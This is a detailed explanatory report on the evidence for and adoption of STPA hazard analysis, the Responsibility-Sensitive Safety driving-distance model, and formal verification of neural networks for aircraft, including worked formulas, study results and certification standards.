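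| Specify what an analysis must contain | SAE J3307 |

The boundaries are debatable. Nouri, Berger and Törner write in *On STPA for Distributed Development of Safe Autonomous Driving* (2023) that Regulation 157 recommends STPA, but the regulation names it alongside FMEA and fault trees and also allows similar methods. *STPA* (2024), from the UN's aviation agency, ICAO, supports safety experts who choose the method. None of the documents in the table obliges a company to use STPA, but SAE International's J3307, *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Standard for All Industries* (2025), allows for a customer such as a defence ministry to require it in a contract.

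### Evidence of use

Google has published the most detailed account of a company using STPA. Google's site reliability engineers, who keep the company's online services running, apply the method to purely software systems to look for the causes of future outages.

Falzone and Treynor Sloss illustrate STPA with an outage from 2021. A program automatically reduced the computing quota of any service that seemed to be using less than its allowance. It received a usage figure for a critical service that was far too low, and scheduled a cut. The designers had built in a several-week delay so that someone could step in, but nobody received a warning, and the cut caused a major outage. The analysis identified a problem in the feedback to the program, which engineers had studied much less than the program's calculations. Because the example is a past outage, it doesn't show that STPA would have predicted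 the failure.

An example from Theo Klein, an engineer on Google Maps, is better evidence because the analysis came before anyone had built the system. In Google's podcast *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*, he describes a planned program that would compare each new file of road closures with the previous one and add the differences to the map. Colleagues had approved the design, but in 90 minutes of STPA, Klein and the developers found about three gaps. In one, if an update failed to reach the map, the next two files compared would match, so the program would add nothing, the closure would stay missing, and drivers could end up in the middle of a parade.

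Falzone and Treynor Sloss report that Google's analyses each took weeks of engineering time and found hundreds of scenarios, which engineers addressed with quick fixes and longer redesigns. If that is accurate, STPA has changed designs at Google, but no outsider has checked their account.

The method has spread unevenly among Google's engineers. Holthaus writes in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* that training began in 2021 with a class of 40. Registration for a later three-day workshop filled within days, but only about half of those registered came, and most who came never tried STPA on their own systems. Google's page on STAMP also describes the company as "exploring" the model. Google was still interested in March 2026, when its staff helped teach the session *STPA Hazard Analysis Practice* (Thomas, Klein and Holthaus, 2026) at MIT's workshop.

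The FAA sponsored a trial in which specialists from regulators and other agencies, including NASA and the European regulator EASA, learned STPA and applied it to systems that regulators had already approved. *Regulator Evaluations of STPA in Aviation* (vanHoudt and Thomas, 2025) describes one such system, engine software that shuts down an engine stuck at high thrust. Shutting down the engine protects an aircraft on the runway but endangers it in flight. The analysis identified ways the software could shut down both engines, including one in which nothing failed and the pilot only moved the thrust levers faster than usual in certain conditions. The participants then learned that the software had shut down both engines in two real incidents, in 2016 and 2018, because of flaws that matched their findings.

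This is impressive because the analysts did not know about the incidents. It would be more impressive if the presentation also gave the number of reported flaws that turned out not to matter. Afterwards, 87% of the participants thought safety assessments should include STPA, and 75% expected they would. These percentages would fit a group of just 16. John Thomas, who ran the project with the FAA's Johannes vanHoudt, also co-wrote the handbook. Their full report is explicitly not FAA policy.

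That report, Thomas and Van Houdt's *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (2024), gives one reason why STPA has been adopted slowly. A manufacturer that finds new dangers with a better method and tells the regulator may face a longer certification and questions that its competitors avoid. Without clear rules on new methods, companies have little reason to share what they find.

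Carmakers' membership of the SAE task force shows that some of their engineers practise STPA, but not how often. Nouri and colleagues, two of whom work at Volvo Cars, interviewed 14 safety experts in Sweden about obstacles to its use. An STPA requires a model of the whole system, but carmakers buy much of a car from suppliers who guard their designs. Twelve of the 14 said that carmakers and suppliers do not share full technical details, and 12 said that a supplier of a subsystem does not receive the definition of the complete function. Without that definition, the supplier can't do the first step properly. Nouri and colleagues propose a version in which each supplier analyses only its own part and takes its safety requirements from the carmaker's analysis. Eleven of the experts preferred this version for suppliers.

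The research literature is a poor guide to industrial use of STPA. Patriarca and colleagues surveyed publications on STAMP and its methods, and Patient Safety Learning's *The past and present of System-Theoretic Accident Model And Processes (STAMP)* (2021) lists their main findings. Most publications showed no visible industry involvement, some did not cover all the steps or results of an analysis, and many proposed modifications. Companies have little reason to publish their hazard analyses, so the review can't show how many carry them out. But it suggests that much of the work on STPA is researchers trying the method on examples and adjusting it.

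### Comparisons with older methods

Leveson and Thomas write in the handbook that, in all the comparisons, STPA found every scenario the older methods found, along with many more, and took much less time and money. Two studies published before the handbook appeared in March 2018 don't fit that claim.

*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) divided 21 students into three groups. Each group used STPA, FMEA and fault trees once, each time on a different system: train doors, anti-lock brakes, or a device that warns pilots of nearby aircraft. The students had two hours per task to list safety requirements for the software.

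| Method | Share of all requirements found | Share of requirement types covered | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 0.443 | 0.70 | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 0.326 | 0.60 | 94 minutes |
| Fault trees | 0.231 | 0.30 | 88 minutes |

STPA scored highest on requirements but took the longest. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the requirements measure "recall", which normally means the share of known correct answers that someone finds. Here the three figures add up to exactly 1, so each is a method's share of everything the students wrote down, and a longer list scores higher whether or not its entries matter. The gap narrows after allowing for time, with the STPA groups producing about 23% of the total per hour, compared with 21% for FMEA and 16% for fault trees. Each group handed in one joint list per task, so the results come from only nine lists. They favour STPA over fault trees for beginners working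 on software, but show only a small advantage over FMEA.

In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (2017), Sulaman, Beer and colleagues applied both methods to a collision avoidance system with automatic braking, much like the example above. STPA produced 22 hazards and FMEA 21. Eleven of the STPA hazards matched 13 from the FMEA, because two of them each covered two FMEA entries. STPA found 11 hazards that FMEA missed, and FMEA found eight that STPA missed. STPA gave more detailed causes, especially for communication errors, but Sulaman and colleagues judged the overall results similar. Each analysis was done by a different person, which could explain some of the differences between the lists. Even so, the eight hazards that STPA missed contradict the handbook's claim that STPA finds everything the older methods do.

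The remaining comparisons either support the same conclusion or are weak evidence. In *Empirical studies of methods for safety and security co-analysis of autonomous boat* (2018), STPA with a security extension helped analysts find more hazards than a variant of FMEA, but could take longer. Leveson and colleagues reworked an aircraft wheel-brake example from ARP 4761, aviation's guideline on safety assessment, and reported hazards that the original analysis had missed. One engineer in a mailing-list discussion, *A comparison of STPA and ARP 4761* (2014), accepted that reworking an existing example is a standard way to compare methods, but was wary of generalising from it.

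STPA seems to help engineers find problems in software and in the interactions between components that they would otherwise miss. The evidence supports using it alongside FMEA, but not as a replacement.

### Effort, skill and probabilities

The handbook answers complaints about effort by saying that finding a flaw early saves expensive redesign later, but none of the comparisons measured such savings. Sulaman's group described the effort as "moderate" in an earlier paper on the braking system, *Hazard analysis of collision avoidance system using STPA*. Google's 90-minute session suggests that a small analysis can take little effort when someone experienced leads it.

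That experience matters because results depend on the analyst. *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) uses as an expert benchmark a published analysis of emergency braking that lists an inadequate or missing sensor signal as a hazard. By the handbook's rules this is a cause, and starting from it could lead analysts to overlook crashes in which the sensors work. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) offers a fixed structure for loss scenarios, to help beginners who get stuck and let reviewers look for gaps. This should make analyses more consistent, but it can't reveal a controller that someone left out of the diagram in step 2.

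STPA also gives no probabilities. In an FMEA, engineers usually score each failure for severity, likelihood and ease of detection, and multiply the scores to decide what to fix first. Sulaman and colleagues note that STPA has no such step, which is a drawback for a team facing hundreds of scenarios. Leveson and Thomas reply that software and people don't fail at random, so failure rates for them mean little. Even for hardware, estimated failure rates can be wrong. The maker of one aircraft's lithium-ion batteries estimated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

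The reply is persuasive about software but doesn't explain how to decide what to fix first. Klein's team departs from the MIT method by ranking scenarios according to how many ways they can occur and how much prevention would cost. J3307 has an appendix on estimating risk. Where a regulator sets a numerical target, as aviation regulators do for catastrophic failures, engineers still need another method to show that they meet it.

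As of December 2026, STPA is at level 2 in the car, aviation, nuclear and medical industries. No regulator seems to require it generally, so it reaches level 3 only where individual contracts demand it, if any do. Carmakers use it, but the public record doesn't show how many do so routinely or which designs they changed as a result. Google reports that STPA has reached level 5 on some of the company's systems, although most engineers who took the workshop had not adopted it. Researchers have begun to apply it to the risk of people losing control of AI systems, as in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), but this work is still at level 1.

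## Responsibility-Sensitive Safety: a formula for safe driving distance

An STPA of emergency braking produces the constraint that a car must keep a safe distance from objects ahead, but engineers must still decide how many metres that is. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of rules and formulas for calculating that distance. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017).

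"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" proposes an alternative to relying on test miles. Its target is one fatal accident per billion hours of driving, a thousandth of the rate for human drivers. Showing that on the road would take around 30 billion miles, and engineers would have to start again after every change to the planning software.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is meant to ensure that a self-driving car never causes a crash. It doesn't guarantee that the car will never be in one, because a car boxed in on a motorway can't stop others from hitting it. RSS turns five common-sense rules into mathematics: don't hit the car in front, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on right of way, take care where visibility is poor, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

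### Calculating the following distance

Suppose the car in front brakes as hard as it can. The car behind takes a moment to respond, and in the worst case it is accelerating during that moment. It then brakes, perhaps less hard than the car in front. To stop in time, it must have started at least this far back:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² ÷ (2b) − u² ÷ (2c)

If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

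| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| d | Minimum gap between the two cars | |
| v | Speed of the rear car | 30 m/s (67 mph) |
| u | Speed of the front car | 30 m/s |
| ρ | Response time before the rear car brakes | 0.5 s |
| a | Hardest acceleration of the rear car during the response time | 3 m/s² |
| b | Braking that the rear car will at least achieve | 4 or 6 m/s² |
| c | Hardest braking by the front car | 8 m/s² |

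During the response time, the rear car travels 15.4 metres and speeds up to 31.5 m/s. If it then brakes at 4 m/s², it needs another 124 metres to stop, or about 139 in total. The front car stops in 56 metres, so the gap has to be at least 83 metres. If the rear car can brake at 6 m/s², a gap of 42 metres is enough.

RSS also specifies what the car must do when the gap becomes too small. After the response time, it has to brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The proof that this prevents a collision is by induction. The gap was safe until it became too small, so at that moment the car still has just enough room to stop. It either stops or gets back to a safe gap, and the same argument applies the next time the gap becomes too small. The car can check each nearby road user separately and obey the strictest result, which keeps the computation manageable in traffic.

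The mathematics has held up fairly well. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formalised the following-distance part of RSS in a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a proof, and proved that no collision occurs under the model's assumptions. But in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) had found a case that the formula does not cover. The 2017 proof assumes that the front car can brake harder than the rear one. If the front car could brake at only 4 m/s² and the rear car at 8 m/s², the formula would allow a gap of zero at 30 metres per second. The rear car needs less road to stop, but it starts braking half a second late and would hit the front car before either had stopped. Their corrected formula gives a gap of about 2.4 metres. Philip Koopman is the main author of UL 4600 and Jack Weast worked for Intel, so the paper was a joint effort to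 test RSS as well as a criticism of it.

### Choosing the values

The guarantee holds only if the assumed values do, and the rear car can't determine how hard the car ahead is able to brake. In slides published by NIST, the American standards institute, Weast listed maximum braking from 8.2 m/s² for a 1996 Honda Civic to 12.6 m/s² for a 2018 Porsche 911 GT3. If a company assumed a maximum of 8 m/s² and its car followed the Porsche at 42 metres, its car could hit the Porsche at about 16 m/s (35 mph).

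Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledged the problem. A higher value for the front car's braking is safer but makes the car more timid, and with no upper limit the car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still. They argued that regulators should set the values. Regulators have set a few, though not for use in RSS. A January 2022 overview of the standard IEEE 2846 from IEEE (2022), the engineering association that publishes it, quotes a German rule that lets automated vehicles assume braking of at most 10 m/s² by vehicles in front. UN Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping includes a driver model that assumes 7 m/s², according to *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). In the example, with the rear car braking at 6 m/s², these choices give very different distances:

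| Assumed hardest braking by the front car | Minimum gap |
|---|---|
| 7 m/s² (UN driver model) | 34 m |
| 8 m/s² (the example above) | 42 m |
| 10 m/s² (German rule) | 53 m |
| 12.6 m/s² (Porsche) | 62 m |
| No limit | 98 m |

Koopman and colleagues point out that the rear car's own braking is also uncertain, because of ice, slopes, bends, worn tyres and overheated brakes. A car that always allowed for an icy hill would keep such a long distance that few people would want to ride in it. To avoid this, they propose dividing driving conditions into small regions, each with its own fixed limits. The proof then holds within each region, and the remaining uncertainty is whether the car has correctly recognised which region it is in.

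This is a reasonable reply, but it makes the proof depend on the car's perception of the road. Researchers are still working on the problem. *VLM-CASE* (2026) observes that no single set of values suits all conditions, and proposes using an AI model that interprets images to adapt the safety margins.

### Perception errors and dense traffic

RSS uses the distances and speeds that the car's sensors and software supply. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) points out that if the car doesn't detect the vehicle ahead, it isn't guaranteed to obey even the first rule. Proving properties of the neural networks that do the detecting is a separate field of research.

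The 2017 paper proposes redundancy. If two independent sensing systems each made a dangerous mistake about once in 32,000 hours, both would do so in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Engineers could check each system on roughly 100,000 hours of recorded driving instead of the 30 billion miles they would otherwise need. The weak point is the assumption of independence. Heavy spray, for instance, could affect both a camera and a laser scanner, and even a modest tendency to fail together would make the combined rate much worse than one in a billion.

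Another common complaint is that RSS is too cautious. *ScenePilot* (2026) describes the RSS distances as intentionally conservative, desirable for safety guarantees but unhelpful for finding difficult test cases. Longer gaps also reduce the number of cars a lane can carry. If cars 4.5 metres long all drove at 30 metres per second, a lane would carry about 1,230 an hour with 83-metre gaps, compared with 2,330 with 42-metre gaps. Human drivers would also move into the longer gaps, and a car following RSS would have to drop back each time.

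Mobileye and Intel reply that companies can tune the values. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) describes these values as setting a "culturally sensitive balance between safety and usefulness". Mobileye's *Vision Zero* (2019) adapts RSS to assist human drivers, with a different braking pattern meant to preserve traffic flow. Tuning makes RSS usable but doesn't remove the trade-off, because the shorter distance is safe only if the car can brake as hard as the formula assumes. The calibration studies that *VLM-CASE* reviews suggest that copying average human behaviour doesn't remove it either, since the resulting values may be too lax in bad conditions and too cautious in good ones.

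### From a formula to a list of assumptions

Intel and Mobileye promoted RSS early on as a basis for standards, and much of the evidence of its adoption comes from them. In July 2018 the Chinese technology company Baidu announced that it would put RSS in Apollo, its open-source driving software, and in a commercial version, according to Intel's *Baidu to Integrate Mobileye's Responsibility Sensitive Safety Model Into Apollo Program*. Baidu demonstrated the open-source version in January 2019. That month Intel (2019) also reported that China ITS had approved a proposal for a standard based on RSS. Intel chaired the group that would write the standard, with members from Chinese universities, a highway research institute and the mapping company Autonavi.

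According to Mobileye, the resulting standard, 0116-2019, uses RSS to define minimum safe distance, dangerous situations and proper responses. This is the clearest case of a standard adopting the model itself. The publisher, the China ITS Industry Alliance, issues voluntary standards, though Mobileye calls it the standards body for the world's largest car market. China's mandatory standard of July 2026 is a separate document.

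IEEE 2846 began with a similar aim. Tom's Hardware's *IEEE to Develop Standard for AV Decision-Making Based on Mobileye RSS* reported in late 2019 that IEEE would develop a rules-based mathematical model, with RSS as the starting point and Weast in charge. The working group also included Intel's rivals. By mid-2020, its vice chair was from Waymo and its secretary from Uber ATG, and the group was surveying other formal models alongside RSS.

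The standard's scope shrank during development. A status report from IEEE (2020) describes a standard that would set out minimum assumptions about road users and define one example model that conformed to them. The next report, from IEEE (2021), no longer lists the example model among the draft's main parts, which are scenarios with assumptions, attributes that safety models share, and ways to check conformance.

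IEEE published the standard, IEEE 2846, in April 2022. According to IEEE's description, the binding part defines "a minimum set of assumptions regarding reasonably foreseeable behaviors of other road users". The common attributes of safety models are in the informative part, which imposes no requirements, so the standard doesn't require the RSS formula. It also doesn't cover perception and prediction errors or guarantee the safety of the whole system.

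The assumptions do resemble the inputs to RSS. For a car following another vehicle, the working group's overview lists one required assumption, that the vehicle ahead brakes no harder than some maximum. The overview gives a symbol for this maximum, which is c in the formula above, but no number. "Reasonably foreseeable" means technically possible and with a "credible or measurable rate of occurrence", and people could easily disagree about whether a Porsche's hardest braking meets that definition. A later document, IEEE 3321-2024, covers ways to choose and validate the values, according to IEEE (2024).

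The record contains no explanation of why the model dropped out, but the voting rules probably made it hard to keep. Fierce Electronics' *New safety standard governs self-driving cars* reports that the group had about 30 member organisations, including Nvidia, Waymo, Zoox and Qualcomm, with one vote each. The members had little reason to endorse a formula from the chair's employer, but they could all use a shared list of assumptions. The outcome partly matches what Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had asked for. They wanted an outside authority to decide which assumptions a driver may make, but they also wanted actual numbers, which the list did not provide.

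Intel's role then shrank. Weast stepped down in 2022, and by January 2023 the officers came from Uber, Waymo and Zoox, according to IEEE (2023).

### Rival models and use in vehicles

In March 2019 the chipmaker Nvidia announced its own model, Safety Force Field. It assigns each road user a "safety procedure", such as braking to a stop, and blocks any action after which these procedures could no longer prevent a collision. Within a week, Mobileye's chief executive, Amnon Shashua, accused Nvidia of copying RSS. In Mobileye's *Innovation Requires Originality* (2019), he matched the two models term by term and noted that Nvidia had backed out of a proposed partnership on safety. The resemblance he describes is close, but he had an interest in the dispute. He also wrote that Mobileye had shared RSS openly and held intellectual property rights to it, which may have left competitors wary.

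Nvidia has included Safety Force Field in its software kit for carmakers. A sample program in the documentation marks combinations of steering and acceleration as safe or unsafe, and can replace an unsafe one before the car acts on it. Developers can therefore use the model, but the sample doesn't show which cars on the road run it. Another alternative, Rulebooks, came from the driverless-car company nuTonomy and ranks driving rules by importance, so that a car that must break a rule breaks the least important one.

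The UN chose its own tests for automated lane keeping. Slides from SIP-adus, a Japanese research programme on automated driving, give the rule in Regulation 157 for a vehicle that cuts in. An automated car closing on that vehicle at 10 metres per second must avoid a collision if the gap is more than about 12 metres. With the values used earlier and braking of 6 m/s², RSS would treat any gap below 73 metres as dangerous if the automated car were travelling at 30 metres per second and the vehicle ahead at 20. The UN rule assumes that the other vehicle keeps its speed, while RSS allows for it to brake hard. The UN rule also sets which crashes a system must be able to avoid, whereas RSS determines when the car should start braking.

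There is little evidence that companies other than Mobileye run RSS in vehicles. Koopman and colleagues reported in 2019 that Intel and Mobileye had deployed it in their test fleet, and Mobileye markets it as part of its driving systems. Intel also announced that planned fleets with Volkswagen in Israel and with Beijing's public transport company would use RSS, but both plans involved Mobileye. The car-parts supplier Valeo agreed to fund research on RSS and help draft standards, which doesn't show that it uses RSS in a product.

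Baidu is the best candidate for independent use of RSS. Intel says that Baidu's open Apollo platform already uses *ad-rss-lib*, Intel's free software library that implements RSS. But the notes for Apollo 9.0 in ApolloAuto's *Releases* restrict its models and methods to research and discourage commercial use, so we can't tell from the open version what Baidu's driverless taxis run. Intel's library never included the RSS rules on hidden road users or evasive manoeuvres. Intel has stopped maintaining it, and the project became read-only in August 2025, according to Intel's *C++ Library for Responsibility Sensitive Safety*.

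RSS has done better as a measuring tool. *Metrics and Assumptions in Safety Assurance* (Weast, 2020) describes metrics from Arizona's Institute of Automated Mobility that use RSS distances to count how often a vehicle gets too close to others through its own actions. The driving simulator CARLA includes Intel's RSS library, and researchers continue to extend the model, for example in *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026).

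The formula has reached level 2 through the Chinese alliance's standard, and probably level 4 inside Mobileye, where its inventors could put it into products themselves. No regulator appears to require it, and there is no public record of it changing a design or release decision. The more general idea, that developers should state what they assume about other road users, has reached level 2 through IEEE 2846, and companies that compete with Mobileye support it.

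## Verifying neural networks for aircraft

The proof behind RSS assumes the car knows where other vehicles are, and a driverless car gets much of that knowledge from neural networks. A neural network is a long calculation whose numbers, called weights, come from training on examples. Testing shows only what the network does with the inputs engineers try. Researchers in neural-network verification aim to prove how it behaves for every input in a region. Much of their work has used networks for aircraft collision avoidance. Aviation regulators already accept mathematical proofs about ordinary software.

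### How a proof works

An engineer states a property by choosing a region of inputs and a safe set of outputs. The property holds if every input in the region gives an output in the safe set. A program called a verifier looks for a counterexample, an input in the region whose output is outside the safe set. The verifier either finds one, shows that none exists, or runs out of time.

Most of a network's arithmetic consists of weighted sums, which are easy to reason about. The difficulty comes from units such as the ReLU, which passes on a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Take a network with one input x, two ReLUs a and b, and an output y:

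a = max(0, x)

b = max(0, 1 − x)

y = a + b

Suppose x can be anything from −1 to 2, and y must stay below 2.5. A quick check gives a maximum of 2 for a and 2 for b, so y is at most 4. That doesn't prove the property, because it ignores the fact that a and b can't both be large for the same x. The verifier can instead split each ReLU into two cases: active, when it passes its input on, and inactive, when it outputs zero. In each combination of cases, y has a simple formula:

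| a | b | Values of x | Formula for y | Largest y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Active | 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Active | Inactive | 1 to 2 | x | 2 |
| Inactive | Active | −1 to 0 | 1 − x | 2 |
| Inactive | Inactive | None | | |

The output never exceeds 2, so the property holds. If the limit had been 1.5, the second row would have given a counterexample, such as x = 1.8.

Two ReLUs have four combinations of active and inactive states, and n ReLUs have 2ⁿ. With 300 ReLUs there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations, too many to check one by one. The problem is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Practical verifiers therefore avoid splitting a ReLU into its two cases where they can. If x could only lie between 0.2 and 0.8, for example, both ReLUs would always be active and neither would need splitting.

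### Reluplex and ACAS Xu

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for solving sets of linear equations and inequalities. Its verifier treats the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables and at first allows their values to violate the ReLU function. It corrects these violations one at a time, and splits a ReLU into its active and inactive cases only after correcting it five times. It also narrows the possible range of each variable as it runs, which can show that other ReLUs are always active or always inactive. Often, only about a tenth of the ReLUs had to be split.

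Reluplex was tested on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. ACAS Xu gives one of five instructions: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Its developers had stored the correct instruction for each situation in a table of over 2 gigabytes, which was a concern for aircraft computers with little memory. As a possible replacement, the developers trained 45 neural networks that together take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs and five inputs, which are the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. The network scores each instruction, and the system gives the one with the lowest score.

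Earlier certification work on the system had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but simulations can't rule out a bad answer somewhere between the tested points. Katz and colleagues checked ten properties:

| Property | Networks checked | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold when the other aircraft is distant and much slower | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
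| "Clear of conflict" never has the worst score in similar conditions | 36 | Proved for 1, refuted for 35 | 23 hours |
| The network never gives "clear of conflict" in certain situations with the other aircraft directly ahead (two properties) | 42 for each property | Proved for all | 11 hours |
| The network behaves consistently in a particular situation (four properties) | 1 for each property | Proved for all | 89 hours, including 50 for one property |
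| The network never gives a strong turn when the vertical separation is large | 1 | No answer | |
| After a weak left turn, with large vertical separation, the network gives only "clear of conflict" or another weak left | 1 | Refuted | 11 hours |

Reluplex tested 171 combinations of property and network. It proved that the property held in 130, refuted it in 36 and ran out of time on five. The 166 proofs and refutations took about ten days of computing.

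In 35 of the refutations, the fault was in the property, because the networks tend to repeat their previous instruction and this was acceptable in those cases. The remaining refutation showed a real disagreement with the original table, and the developers planned to fix that disagreement by retraining. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, so the verifier confirmed a known fault.

The proofs also have limits. Reluplex uses ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds numbers, and Katz and colleagues acknowledged that their checks on rounding errors did not guarantee a correct answer. Each property concerns a single instruction from a single network. Proving that two aircraft never collide would require modeling how they move over a series of instructions, which the paper left to future work.

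### What verifiers could do by 2026

Researchers have compared their verifiers in an annual competition since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest, which eleven teams entered, up from eight the year before (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The ACAS Xu part had 186 checks, each with a 116-second limit. Three of the 13 tools solved them all, finding that 139 properties held and 47 did not. These checks included the five on which Reluplex had run out of time. Some of the improvement comes from faster hardware, since all three tools used graphics processors.

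The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, did less well on some other networks:

| Networks | Weights in each network | Checks | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 186 |
| Bearing-life estimators from Collins Aerospace | 60,000 to 262,000 | 62 | 62 |
| VGGNet-16, an image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 |
| Small vision transformers, another type of image classifier | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 |
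| Image classifiers in a benchmark with many deliberately hard checks | Not listed | 60 | 38 |
| All 24 benchmarks in the main part of the competition | | 3,373 | 3,164 |

A check counts as solved if the tool either proves the property or finds a counterexample. Network size is not the only obstacle, since the tool solved every check on the largest network but only 62% of those on the tiny transformers. The type of network and the size of the input region also matter. Some of the VGGNet-16 checks, for instance, let only one pixel change.

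Finding faults is also easier than proving there are none, because one bad input is enough. On another Collins network, with 1.2 million inputs, four tools found counterexamples to all six properties.

Eight of the 13 tools returned at least one result that the organisers marked as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. The winner had one such result and the fourth-placed tool had 94. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer checks, but that benchmark is a weak test for false proofs because it leaves out most cases with known counterexamples. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks. An aircraft certifier could hardly accept a proof from such a tool without an independent check. The organisers hope eventually to require tools to output proofs that another program can check.

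Building a verifier has become much easier. Claude Code, an AI coding agent, wrote Vibecheck, the second-placed tool, over two months. Vibecheck solved 3,108 checks with no wrong answers. Engineers still have to decide which properties to prove, however. Slides from Collins Aerospace (2026) also still list scale and tools designed for experts among the barriers to formal methods (mathematical proof).

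### The route to certification

Regulators grade aircraft software from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where it would have no effect on safety. For the higher levels, developers have to trace the code to written requirements and show that their tests exercise all of it. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) explains that this works badly for neural networks because nobody can trace a single weight to a requirement, and one test can exercise the whole network, so full coverage is almost no evidence that the network is safe. Mathematical proofs could supply some of the missing evidence.

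EASA, the European regulator, asks for "learning assurance" in its 2021 and 2024 concept papers on machine learning. This is evidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the network performs well enough on new data. EASA will not at first accept machine-learning components at levels A or B. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it is still exploring formal methods as an acceptable way to meet its objectives.

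EASA tried formal methods with Collins Aerospace, an American avionics company, on a network that estimates how long a mechanical bearing will last. The network supports maintenance on the ground, so an error is less dangerous than one in flight. The resulting report, EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* (April 2023), concludes that formal methods can help to check a network's stability, robustness and intended behaviour, but that the tools need to handle larger networks. It recommends no specific method or tool. Collins had a commercial interest in the result; its slides (Collins Aerospace, 2023) describe the project as "positioning Collins as a tech leader in the area". The company also gave bearing-life networks to the verification competition, where seven tools solved every check in 2026, so the tools seem good enough for networks of that size.

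The American regulator, the FAA, works case by case. It has agreed with Collins on how to certify a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, who decide whether to follow the advice. The function is at level D. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works at Collins, list the evidence Collins submitted: a description of the network and its intended use, an account of the data and training, and test results. They don't mention a formal proof. Collins knows more about formal verification than most avionics companies, so the omission suggests that a company can currently get a low-risk network accepted without a formal proof.

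The main attempt at a common standard comes from a joint committee that SAE International and EUROCAE, a European aviation standards body, formed in 2019. The committee is called G-34 at SAE and WG-114 at EUROCAE. Its statement of concerns, SAE International's *AIR6988 Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), assesses whether existing standards suit machine learning and outlines what a new standard would need. The committee then published a taxonomy, SAE International's *AIR6987 Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2024), which is explicitly not guidance.

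The standard itself, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, is late. EUROCAE once gave a target of 31 December 2025. By August 2025, the target was June 2026 and the committee was working through about 1,800 ballot comments, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* still listed the document as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. There is no sign that the committee has published it since.

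The draft covers formal methods. In a EUROCAE (2025) video, Darren Cofer of Collins, also an author of the certification paper, discusses how the draft uses them. Public descriptions of the draft do not present proof as required or specify how much testing it could replace. They describe a standard built around objectives, so proof will most likely be one optional way to meet some of them.

The FAA has criticised the draft for focusing on the development process and paying too little attention to the finished model. This could help formal verification, because a proof is evidence about the finished model.

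### A benchmark without an aircraft

ACAS Xu suits researchers because the networks are public and small, their inputs are physical quantities, and short inequalities can express the properties. In 2017 the checks were also hard but mostly possible, so they separated good verifiers from bad ones. These advantages have little to do with flying. Once several groups had used the networks, others had a reason to use them too, so that they could compare results. Three other benchmarks in the 2026 competition use or adapt ACAS Xu networks, and *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) still cites the original result as a sign that the technique could work on real networks. EASA also chose ACAS Xu as one of three test cases for a research project on approving machine learning.

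None of this requires an aircraft to carry the networks, and there is no public record of one that does. They were an early prototype, and the industry standard for ACAS Xu, published in 2020 by the American standards body RTCA, uses lookup tables. The first issue of ED-324 wouldn't change much, because it only goes up to level C, and collision-avoidance software on airliners generally has to meet the stricter level B. Researchers can publish a faster verifier whatever the rules are, but a manufacturer gains little from a proof until a regulator gives credit for it.

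### Formal methods that did enter avionics

Airbus has used formal methods on ordinary flight software since 2001, as Souyris, Wiels and colleagues describe in *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products* (2009). On the A380, engineers used a tool called Caveat to replace some tests of individual software units with proofs. Another tool, Astrée, uses static analysis, which examines code without running it, to find errors such as division by zero or a number too large for the computer to store. In 2003 Astrée took less than an hour and a half to show that the A340's main flight-control software, with 132,000 lines of code, had no errors of this kind.

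Astrée calculates a range guaranteed to contain every value a variable can take, much like the quick check in the two-ReLU example. If the range is too wide, Astrée raises a false alarm and engineers have to refine the analysis. PyRAT, which came third in the 2026 competition, applies the same general idea to neural networks, so the mathematics alone can't explain why Airbus adopted proofs for conventional software while avionics companies have barely used them for neural networks.

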